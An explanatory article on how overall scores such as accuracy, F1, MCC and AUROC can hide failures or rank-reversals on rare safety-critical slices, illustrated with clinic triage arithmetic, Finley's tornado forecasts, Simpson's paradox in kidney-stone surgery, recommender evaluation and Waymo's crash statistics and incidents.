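# Aggregate Scores That Hide Reversals on Safety-Critical Cases

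## How can the model with the better overall score be the worse one where it matters?

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to answer a question about a new case, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, a message describes an emergency, or a picture contains a cyclist. Before anyone uses the model, its developers run it on a test set, a collection of cases whose right answers they already know, and count how often it gets them right. They usually report one figure for the whole test set, such as "96% correct", which is the model's headline score. People choosing between models usually pick the one with the highest headline score.

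An overall score of this kind counts every error equally, however much harm it does. For a program that sorts patients' messages, filing a description of a heart attack under routine enquiries counts the same as sending a question about parking to a nurse, though it does far more harm. A model can therefore have the better overall score and still make more of the dangerous errors, if dangerous cases are a small enough part of the test set.

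Researchers call such a part a slice. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method built around slices. Its example is a self-driving car whose state-of-the-art object detector fails to detect cyclists at night. The paper reserves the word for subsets that are critical to the application, while *SafeFix* (2025), a method for repairing image classifiers, uses it for any set of images that share a combination of attributes. Most slices in that broader sense are harmless. A safety-critical slice is one, usually rare, in which errors cause much more harm than elsewhere.

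### Two models and 10,000 messages

Suppose a clinic wants software to pick out the emergencies among its incoming messages. The test set holds 10,000 messages, of which 100 are critical (real emergencies) and 9,900 are ordinary. The prevalence, or share of messages that are critical, is therefore 1%. Model A is right on 97% of the ordinary messages and 60% of the critical ones. Model B is right on 96% of the ordinary messages and 90% of the critical ones.

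| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases right, of 9,900 | 9,603 | 9,504 |
| Critical cases right, of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| All cases right, of 10,000 | 9,663 (96.63%) | 9,594 (95.94%) |
| Errors on ordinary cases | 297 | 396 |
| Errors on critical cases | 40 | 10 |

A leads by 0.69 percentage points. It also misses 40 emergencies, against B's 10.

The headline score in the table is accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right. Other measures separate the errors by kind. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real positives (here, real emergencies) that the model catches, 60% for A and 90% for B. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the model raises an alarm, 3% for A and 4% for B. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A raises 357 alarms, 60 of them correct, for a precision of 17%; B raises 486, 90 of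 them correct, for 19%. Precision is low despite the small false positive rates because the prevalence of emergencies is low. Even 3% of the 9,900 ordinary messages is more than the 100 emergencies. If emergencies made up a tenth of the messages, A's precision would be 69% with the same recall and false positive rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about diagnostic tests, whose sensitivity is generally stable while their predictive value changes with the prevalence of the disease.

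Most models give each case a number, and someone chooses the threshold above which that number counts as an alarm. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the recall and false positive rate it produces. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. In any comparison like this one, it is therefore fair to ask whether A would catch as many emergencies as B if the clinic lowered A's threshold, and how many more false alarms that would cause. The example takes both thresholds as fixed.

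Accuracy is also misleading when positive cases are rare. Google points out in its developer guidance that if 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. On the clinic's messages, that model would be more accurate than both A and B.

In the clinic example, the safety-critical slice and the class of interest are the same 100 messages, so accuracy on the slice equals recall. Often the slice and the class differ. A slice of night-time driving pictures, for example, includes some with cyclists and many without, so it has its own recall and false positive rate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a medical imaging model with an accuracy of 0.89 but a sensitivity (recall) of only 0.10 among male patients with a high body mass index. An evaluator who checked only the accuracy on that slice would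 have missed the problem.

### What the average does with a small slice

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write the score on a benchmark (a standard test set) as a weighted mean: take the model's score on each part, multiply it by that part's share of the cases, and add up the results. With only two parts, and with e for the share of critical cases, the gap between two models is

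overall gap = (1 − e) × (gap on ordinary cases) + e × (gap on critical cases).

For A minus B, this gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−30) = 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 points, as in the table. Because emergencies have a weight of 0.01, A's 30-point deficit on them reduces its overall lead by only 0.3 points.

Let e be the share of cases that are critical, g be A's lead on ordinary cases, and h be B's lead on critical ones. A stays ahead overall as long as (1 − e) × g is greater than e × h, which means h must be less than g × (1 − e)/e. When e is 1%, (1 − e)/e is 99, so a one-point lead on ordinary messages can offset a deficit of almost 99 points on emergencies. If B caught all 100 emergencies and A caught two, A would still score higher overall, with 96.05% to B's 96.04%.

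Whoever puts the test set together also affects the ranking, because they set the case mix, the proportion in which the different slices occur. These two models tie when critical cases make up g/(g + h) of the total, which is 1 in 31, or about 3.2%, and B leads above that. On a test set with 5% emergencies, B would lead by 95.7% to 95.15%, even though neither model has changed. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions from overrepresented parts of real benchmarks, accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, often by a statistically significant amount.

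A reversal requires different models to be best on different slices, and this seems to be common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked open-weight language models separately by subject. In English, the median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart. Academic subjects are not safety-critical slices, so this result doesn't show whether rankings also shift where errors are dangerous. In medicine, at least, there is reason to expect the most harmful errors to fall in a small share of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) cites the rough truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones.

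### What a critical error has to cost

Whether B is the better model depends on how much harm a critical error does compared with an ordinary one. B makes 99 more errors than A on ordinary messages and 30 fewer on emergencies. If one critical error does as much harm as k ordinary ones, B is the better choice when 30 × k exceeds 99, or when k is above 3.3. In the general notation, the break-even value of k is ((1 − e) × g) / (e × h). Anyone who picks a model by accuracy is setting k to 1, which treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, probably without meaning to.

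*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image analysis, gives the example of a miss that does five times as much harm as a false alarm. With that weighting, A's errors add up to 497 units of harm (297 from false alarms and 200 from misses) and B's to 446 (396 from false alarms and 50 from misses). If nobody can estimate the relative harms, it recommends reporting the results for each class separately. Net benefit, a measure used in medicine, includes such a weighting in the score itself.

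A factor of 3.3 is very low for a missed emergency, but the break-even factor rises as the slice gets rarer. With one emergency in every 1,000 messages, B's extra false alarms are worth it only if a missed emergency is more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic might well accept that too, but it has to think about it, and for some slices the model with the better overall score will be the right choice.

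The oldest well-documented dispute of this kind concerned tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in a given district, and reported that more than 95% were correct. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the counts in *The Finley Affair*. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, missed another 23 tornadoes, and correctly forecast none on the remaining 2,680 occasions, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

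Gilbert's imaginary forecaster has the higher overall score but catches none of the 51 tornadoes, where Finley caught 28. Finley also raised 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were better if a missed tornado did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, which looks like a low threshold. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports that Finley's superior, General William B. Hazen, ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. If he was right, issuing no forecasts was the better policy. Finley's defenders and Hazen would have disagreed about k, the harm of a missed tornado relative to that of a false alarm, and no accuracy figure could have settled that disagreement.

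### Hidden failure, masked reversal, Simpson reversal

Writers on this subject tend to run together findings that call for different responses.

A hidden failure occurs when a single model does badly on a slice of cases while its overall score looks good. Model A is an example, with 96.63% overall and 60% on emergencies, and finding this doesn't require a comparison with model B. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues documented a serious hidden failure in a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain in the picture, and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can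 kill them. The overall figure looked respectable because drains were present in 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set.

A failure hidden by the overall score is a good reason to repair a model or restrict its use, but not to switch to another, which may be worse. *BoardSafety* (2026) tested whether language models can judge the safe use of electronic development boards. Gemma-3-12B was right on 69.13% of all cases but on only 8 of the 41 that left out information needed for a verdict. None of the other five models did better on those 41 cases, and some got none right.

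In a masked reversal, model A beats model B on the headline score but loses to it on the safety-critical slice. Finley and the forecaster who never forecasts a tornado are such a pair. Chen and colleagues' results on an artificial dataset contain another, though they don't discuss it at length. They scored models by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. A baseline trained with weak supervision (labels from rough rules) scored 96.88 overall against 96.56 for a plain neural network, but it scored lower than the network on both critical slices (44.12 against 52.94, and 43.75 against 68.75).

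Reversals also occur with current methods. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless texts triggered an alarm, one classifier caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. This reversal depends on the threshold, so a developer who can tolerate more false alarms may never see it. In medicine, MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that improved at diagnosis overall but got worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. The researchers found such groups with an algorithm that searches for places where the usual ranking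 of models doesn't hold. Because the algorithm looks for such groups, the result shows that reversals exist in real hospital data but is a poor guide to how often they occur in an arbitrary subgroup.

In a Simpson reversal, one model is better in every slice yet worse overall. The name comes from Simpson's paradox in statistics, and *De-paradox Tree* (2026) describes the strict form of that paradox as one where all the subgroups show the same trend and the total shows the opposite. The comparison between models A and B is not a Simpson reversal, because each model is better in one slice. With accuracy as the score, it could not be one as long as both models answer the same 10,000 messages, because a model that leads in every slice also leads in any average that gives each slice the same weight for both models.

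Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to avoid gender bias and then tested them on questions about other attributes, such as age and physical appearance. Half of the questions left out the information needed to answer, so the right reply was "unknown". Accuracy across all questions rose for every attribute, but accuracy on the unanswerable questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. The paper connects this with Simpson's paradox, but in a Simpson reversal accuracy would have moved in the same direction on the answerable and unanswerable questions, and here it moved in opposite directions. If a stereotyped guess is the harmful error, this is a masked reversal between the retrained and the original models. It also shows that a large enough gain elsewhere can hide a drop on a slice that isn't rare.

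Much of the literature on misleading averages documents only hidden failures. *SafeFix* flags a "bug slice" when a model's accuracy there falls well below that same model's average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a diagnostic that measures how evenly one model's performance spreads over a benchmark. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys work on rare knowledge and argues that single aggregate metrics conceal failures on it. Its illustration is again one model that misses a rare, aggressive cancer. The paper adds that leaderboards rarely publish results by slice. Disaggregated evaluation would supply the missing comparisons. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. Applying it to two models on the same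 cases is enough to tell a masked reversal from a hidden failure. From here on, each case carries one of the three labels, and a study that gives slice results for just one model counts only as evidence of hidden failure, however bad the numbers are.

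## When does a reversal amount to Simpson's paradox?

In the textbook example of Simpson's paradox, Charig and colleagues (1986) compared open surgery for kidney stones with a keyhole operation done through a small puncture in the skin. Each group had 350 patients. Keyhole surgery had the higher success rate overall, but open surgery had the higher rate for both small and large stones. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) gives the counts.

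| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The reversal arose because doctors tended to use keyhole surgery for milder cases and open surgery for severe ones, as Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) note in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. Large stones, which are harder to treat by either method, made up 75% of the open-surgery cases but only 23% of the keyhole cases. If each method had been used on all 700 patients, with its success rate for each stone size unchanged, open surgery would have succeeded 83% of the time and keyhole surgery 78%, which is coincidentally the reverse of their original totals.

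Pearson and Yule mentioned similar effects around 1900, Simpson described this one in 1951, and Blyth named it in 1972. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) define it formally in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*. One option does at least as well as the other in total, while the other does at least as well in every subgroup, and the two must differ either in total or in every subgroup. This definition also covers a weaker form, named after Yule, in which two options are equally good in every subgroup but differ in total. For example, two equally good models can have different total scores if one happens to get easier cases.

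Some writers use the name more loosely. *De-paradox Tree* counts two causes of the paradox, an unequal case mix, as with the kidney stones, and an effect that differs between subgroups, so that some agree with the total and others oppose it. If the second cause were enough, every masked reversal would be a Simpson's paradox, and the name would no longer help in choosing between models. In the strict case, the overall winner is worse in every slice, so it is the wrong choice however much harm an error does in each slice, provided the slices are fixed before the model acts, as stone size is before surgery. In a masked reversal, the right choice depends on how much worse a critical error is than an ordinary one.

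### Why a shared test set rules it out for accuracy

The clinic's two models could not produce a Simpson reversal in accuracy, because they answered the same messages. The general proof is short. Let w be the share of the cases that fall in a given slice, and a and b the accuracies of models A and B on that slice. Then, summing over slices,

overall A − overall B = Σ w·a − Σ w·b = Σ w·(a − b).

If A leads in every slice, every term in the last sum is positive, and so is the total.

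The same proof works for any score that is a plain average over cases, such as an error rate or an average loss per case. It also works for recall, because the real positives are the same for both models. It fails for precision, which is an average over the alarms each model raised. A model that raises most of its alarms in a difficult slice can have higher precision than the other model in every slice but lower precision overall.

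Once the two sides face different cases, the proof no longer holds. Let v be the slice's share of B's cases, while w remains its share of A's. The gap now has two parts:

overall A − overall B = Σ w·(a − b) + Σ (w − v)·b.

The first part compares skill on A's cases, and the second is the effect of the case mix. In the kidney stone example, where A is open surgery, the first part is +4.8 percentage points and the second is −9.4, which add up to the observed deficit of 4.6. The second part is large because the share of small stones differed by 52 points between the groups and keyhole surgery's success rate was 18 points higher on small stones than on large ones.

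A model's overall score always lies between its scores on its worst and best slices. This gives a quick check for comparisons with unequal case mixes. If A's worst slice score is better than B's best, no mix of those slices can put B ahead overall.

### AUROC can reverse on identical cases

The other way to get a Simpson reversal is to use a metric that isn't an average over cases. One such metric is AUROC, which compares pairs made up of one positive and one negative case. In the example below, two models score the same eight cases, and a higher score marks a case as more likely to be positive.

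| | Slice 1 negatives | Slice 1 positives | Slice 2 negatives | Slice 2 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Model B | 2, 4 | 3, 7 | 1, 6 | 5, 8 |

In each slice, model A scores every positive above every negative, for an AUROC of 1.0. Model B ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly in each slice, for an AUROC of 0.75. The pooled slices contain 16 pairs, of which A ranks 12 correctly (0.75) and B ranks 13 (0.81). A therefore has the higher AUROC in each slice but the lower AUROC when the same cases are pooled.

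Eight of the 16 pairs consist of a positive from one slice and a negative from the other, and the per-slice AUROCs leave these pairs out. A ranks only four of the eight correctly because it scores every case in slice 2 above every case in slice 1, so even the negatives in slice 2 outrank the positives in slice 1. B ranks seven correctly. Something similar could happen with scans from two hospitals if one hospital's machine raised a model's scores.

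Whether the pooled figure misleads depends on how the hospitals would use the scores. With a separate threshold for each slice, at 2.5 and 6.5, model A makes no errors. With one threshold for both slices, B does better at some operating points. It can catch three of the four positives with one false alarm, while A has to accept two false alarms to catch three. So an evaluator who finds this pattern should first ask whether the model's users can set a separate threshold for each slice.

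### Recommenders and models that decline to answer

In machine learning, unequal case mixes often come from a system that influences its own test data. A recommender system ranks films or songs by a prediction of how much a user will like them. Developers usually test a new one offline, on existing user ratings, and users mostly rate what the old system showed them. Jadidinejad and colleagues suspected that this favours new models that resemble the old one. They split the test ratings into two strata, one for the few items the old system had probably shown most and one for everything else, and compared models on each.

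They found the following for two standard models, BPR and WMF, on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. The scores are nDCG, which measures how near the top of the list the liked items come, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of ratings (3,445 films) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| 1% of ratings (4 films) | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| Whole test set, scored in the usual way | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| Mean of the two strata, weighted by ratings | 0.343 | 0.351 |

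Each model wins in one of the strata, so this is not Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, although Jadidinejad and colleagues call it that. It is still odd that four films decide the ranking. They can because nDCG scores each user's list as a whole and then averages over users, so, like AUROC, it is not an average over ratings. The plain weighted mean puts WMF first.

The researchers argue that any reasonable evaluation would prefer WMF. This is hard to check on MovieLens because the old system helped select all the rated items. A set of song ratings from Yahoo! allows a better test, because 5,400 of its users also rated ten songs picked at random. In the usual evaluation, BPR beat another model, MF, by 0.270 to 0.266, although MF was better on 92% of the ratings. On the random songs, MF beat BPR by 0.172 to 0.169. These gaps are statistically significant but very small.

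The comparison of all 104 models in the study is more persuasive. For each evaluation method, the researchers measured how closely its ranking agreed with the ranking on random items, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On the Yahoo! songs, the usual method reached 0.62 and the weighted strata 0.71. On a smaller set of coat ratings, the figures were 0.20 and 0.28. Leaving out the most exposed items did better still on the coats (0.51) and about as well as the weighted strata on the songs (0.72). The usual method therefore ranks models on a case mix that the old recommender largely created, which may differ from the mix a new model will be used on.

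In these experiments, both models were scored on the same ratings. That is no longer true when a model can decline to answer and pass a case to a person. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. Model C answers all of them and gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, or 88.0% overall. Model D answers all the easy questions and gets 94% right, but it answers only 20 of the hard ones and gets 55% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 763 out of 820, or 93.0%. D is less accurate than C on both kinds of question, yet its overall accuracy is five points higher. This is a true Simpson reversal, with the same cause as the one in the kidney-stone data.

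An evaluator can remove the reversal by comparing C and D only on the questions that both answered, so that they have the same case mix. That comparison may not settle which one to use. If the people who receive D's 180 unanswered questions get 90% of them right, D and its human helpers together reach 92.5%, well above C. A hospital or company choosing between these whole arrangements should count the helpers' time and mistakes as well as the model's.

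### Automated and human drivers

Driverless cars and human drivers travel on different streets at different hours, so a comparison of their crash rates could mislead in the same way as the kidney-stone totals. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77). It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

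The human figure of 3.77 is already adjusted for case mix. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It then weights each area within a county by the miles its own cars drove there, because denser parts of a city have more crashes. This is like comparing the two kidney operations on the same mix of stones. Finally, Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police.

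The benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for location could easily mislead. But Waymo's highest rate in any of its five areas is 0.86, in Los Angeles, which is less than half the lowest human rate. By the check described earlier, no mix of these five areas could give human drivers a lower overall rate than Waymo.

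Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's relative safety if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much driving in snow.

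Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, the cars had 4% more. This looks like a reversal in one city, but the sample was small and Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. Waymo's own later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes. They count a different kind of crash, so they don't refute the IIHS result, but they make a lasting reversal in Austin unlikely.

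Conditions such as light and type of manoeuvre are harder to compare than cities. The best-known attempt, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, controlling for day of the week and time of day. Dawn or dusk was more common among the automated crashes, with an odds ratio of 5.25 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), as was turning, at 1.99 (1.42 to 2.78). Rain was less common, at 0.34.

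The abstract presents the first two results as conditions in which automated vehicles crash more often than people. The design can't show that, because the study includes only crashes, not trips that ended safely. Suppose automated cars had 90% fewer crashes than people in daylight and 50% fewer at dusk. They would be safer at both times, but the odds ratio for dusk would be 5, because dusk would account for a larger share of their crashes than of people's. Abdel-Aty and Ding themselves write that direct comparisons are not yet viable, since the two groups differ so much in how far they drive.

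There are other reasons to be cautious about the dusk figure. In the raw data, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of automated crashes and 4.9% of human ones, which suggests the opposite, although the automated total includes cars with only driver assistance. Controlling for time of day also probably removed much of the variation in light before the researchers estimated its effect. Their data run only to 2023 and come from several companies' vehicles. The study gave good reasons to examine turning and low light closely, but it found no masked reversal.

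Waymo's breakdown by type of crash is closer to a proper test, because it uses rates per mile. Among injury crashes, Waymo's lead is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where its cars had 88 crashes and human drivers would be expected to have 169. At intersections, the figures are 15 and 404. Waymo's cars did not do worse than the benchmark in any category. However, the categories are broad, and they don't cover the failures that have most worried regulators.

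One group of failures involves road works. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing recurring incursions into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, on 5 November according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the Highway 101 site. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had now halted its California freeway service twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

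The other group involves school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. A federal investigation began in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December the company announced a software recall but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. By then Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

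The problem continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases by late January 2026, some of them after the software update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another on 25 March.

These cases may be a masked reversal, with Waymo safer than people overall but more dangerous around buses and road works, but no one has published the figures needed to show it. Calculating a rate for school buses requires the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus as well as the number of illegal passes. Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents under investigation involved a collision, EVMagz reports. The encounter figure is national, while the 23 cases come from one district, so dividing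 one by the other would mean little. There is no matching figure for human drivers, who also break this law. When federal investigators at the NTSB examined a case from 12 January, they found that six vehicles had passed the stopped bus, including a passenger vehicle following the Waymo car.

The gap in the evidence is wider still for construction closures. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't cover the roads from which California barred the company's cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that about 5% of automated crashes and 1.3% of human ones happened at work zones or earlier traffic incidents. But these are again shares of crashes, not crash rates, and most of the difference seems to come from driver-assistance cars, whose share was about 7.5 percentage points higher than that of fully automated cars.

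On present evidence, both groups are hidden failures. A crash rate also misses failures of this kind, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that such events are real safety incidents even when they injure nobody. That seems right, since a child's safety at a bus stop depends on every driver stopping.

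### Can a lower average shift the risk onto other people?

Even a fair comparison of averages does not show who gets hurt. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen make this point in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They accept that automated vehicles should cause less total harm than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough.

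Total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. In one hypothetical case, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Nothing so extreme is likely. In a milder version from the researcher Noah Goodall, a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The public would probably reject such a trade, especially when the added risk falls on people who are already vulnerable. A 2020 report on ethics for the European Commission takes the similar position that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total goes down.

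Koopman and Widen also make a legal argument. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the case before them, and a long record of safe driving is no defence for running a red light. They think a computer driver should meet the same standard, with the manufacturer held responsible.

Koopman and Widen doubt that a benefit to car passengers can make up for a new danger to pedestrians. This goes further than the clinic example, where a large enough benefit on one side could always outweigh a harm on the other. Someone who thinks only the total number of deaths matters will accept Goodall's trade, and better data won't settle that disagreement.

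Koopman and Widen also warn that a better average may come from the vehicle's equipment rather than the computer driver. Suppose automated vehicles have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the human fleet, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might then be worse than a person driving the same car. They call this a risk subsidy. It is another case-mix effect, with vehicle equipment in place of stone size. In a real example they cite from Goodall's work, early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although the cars were said to be much safer than the average American vehicle either way.

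Waymo's figures are the best available reply to Koopman and Widen, though the company did not write them as one. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. On city streets, people outside the car have so far benefited at least as much as those inside it, so the trade Goodall described has not happened. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, in which deploying automated vehicles when they were slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

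The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are strong evidence against a general shift of risk onto vulnerable road users. The RAND result is a weaker answer to Koopman and Widen, because it again concerns total harm, and they object to judging by the total. Their list of vulnerable groups is also finer than Waymo's categories. It includes children and road workers, who are most exposed when a car ignores a stopped bus or drives into a construction closure, and Waymo's published comparison has no separate figures for either group. A regulator who takes both sides seriously might restrict the cars only where their safety is in doubt. California's order does roughly that, since it bars Waymo from the freeways but not from city streets.

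## Which headline metrics misrank models when the critical class is rare?

Choosing models by accuracy sets k, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, to 1. Each of the other headline scores that researchers consider safer for rare classes also sets a value for k, but the value is implicit in the formula and few users will notice it.

### Scores at a fixed threshold

The usual formulas use four counts. True positives (TP) are the real positives that a model catches, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are false alarms, and true negatives (TN) are the harmless cases the model does not flag. The table shows four scores for the clinic's model B and for a more cautious model, which catches 50 of the 100 emergencies and raises only 20 false alarms.

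| Score | Formula | Cautious model | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)] | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.59 | 0.40 |

B misses 40 fewer emergencies but raises 376 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than 9.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely for a clinic, in which case accuracy, F1 and MCC all rank the wrong model higher. If every alarm sent out an ambulance, the harm ratio might be lower than 9.4, and then balanced accuracy would rank the wrong model higher.

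Accuracy weights each class by its size, whereas balanced accuracy weights both classes equally. This in effect sets k to the number of harmless cases per critical one, which is 99 for the clinic and would be 9,999 if one message in 10,000 were an emergency. But rarity is a poor guide to harm, and Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, describe a "scarcity bias", the assumption that getting a class right must be valuable because the class is rare.

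F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ignores true negatives. A model with a given F1 can add k = (2 − F1)/F1 false alarms for each miss it avoids without changing its score. That is about 5.5 false alarms at B's F1 of 0.31, 2.4 at the cautious model's 0.59, and close to 1 near a perfect score. F1 therefore gives less weight to a miss, relative to a false alarm, as a model's score rises.

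MCC is the correlation between a model's answers and the true labels, and it uses all four counts. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) notes that researchers generally regard it as more robust to imbalance than many standard measures. In the table, MCC still ranks the same model first as F1 does. It also becomes hard to interpret when positives are very rare. The paper rescales MCC to run from 0 to 1, with guessing at 0.5. On this scale, a detector tested on a dataset with 0.19% anomalies could find none of them, classify barely 10% of the normal data correctly, and still score about 0.4.

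Dyrland and colleagues give a general reason for these failures. They show that a score can rank every pair of models correctly for some decision problem only if it is a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights fixed in advance. Accuracy and recall meet this condition, so each ranks models correctly for some decision problem. F1 and MCC do not, so for any value of k they put some pairs of models in the wrong order. Balanced accuracy also fails, because its weights change with prevalence. Prevalence is constant within a single test set, so this objection matters mainly when people use balanced accuracy as a general-purpose metric.

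### When ROC curves cross

The scores above judge a model at one threshold. AUROC covers all of them. As the threshold falls, recall and the false positive rate both rise, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other. AUROC is the area under that curve:

AUROC = ∫ recall d(false positive rate), from 0 to 1.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the model's average recall across all false positive rates, weighted equally. It also equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative.

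Suppose a filter has to find 100 dangerous messages in a million, and there are two new models to choose from, with A again the one with the better headline score. At a false positive rate of 0.001, A has a recall of 0.30 and B has a recall of 0.70. At a false positive rate of 0.1, A's recall is 0.98 and B's is 0.80. Each model's ROC curve consists of straight lines joining its two points to each other and to the corners of the plot at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

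| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 30 | 70 |
| Precision at that rate | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Caught at a false positive rate of 10% | 98 | 80 |
| Precision at that rate | 0.10% | 0.08% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each model raises about 1,000 false alarms, which a team of reviewers might manage, and B catches more than twice as many dangerous messages as A. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 7%, or roughly 69,000 false alarms, and A is ahead at every higher rate. AUROC averages over all false positive rates, so the range below 10% makes up just a tenth of it. B gains only 0.011 of AUROC on A in that range, while A gains 0.081 on B in the rest.

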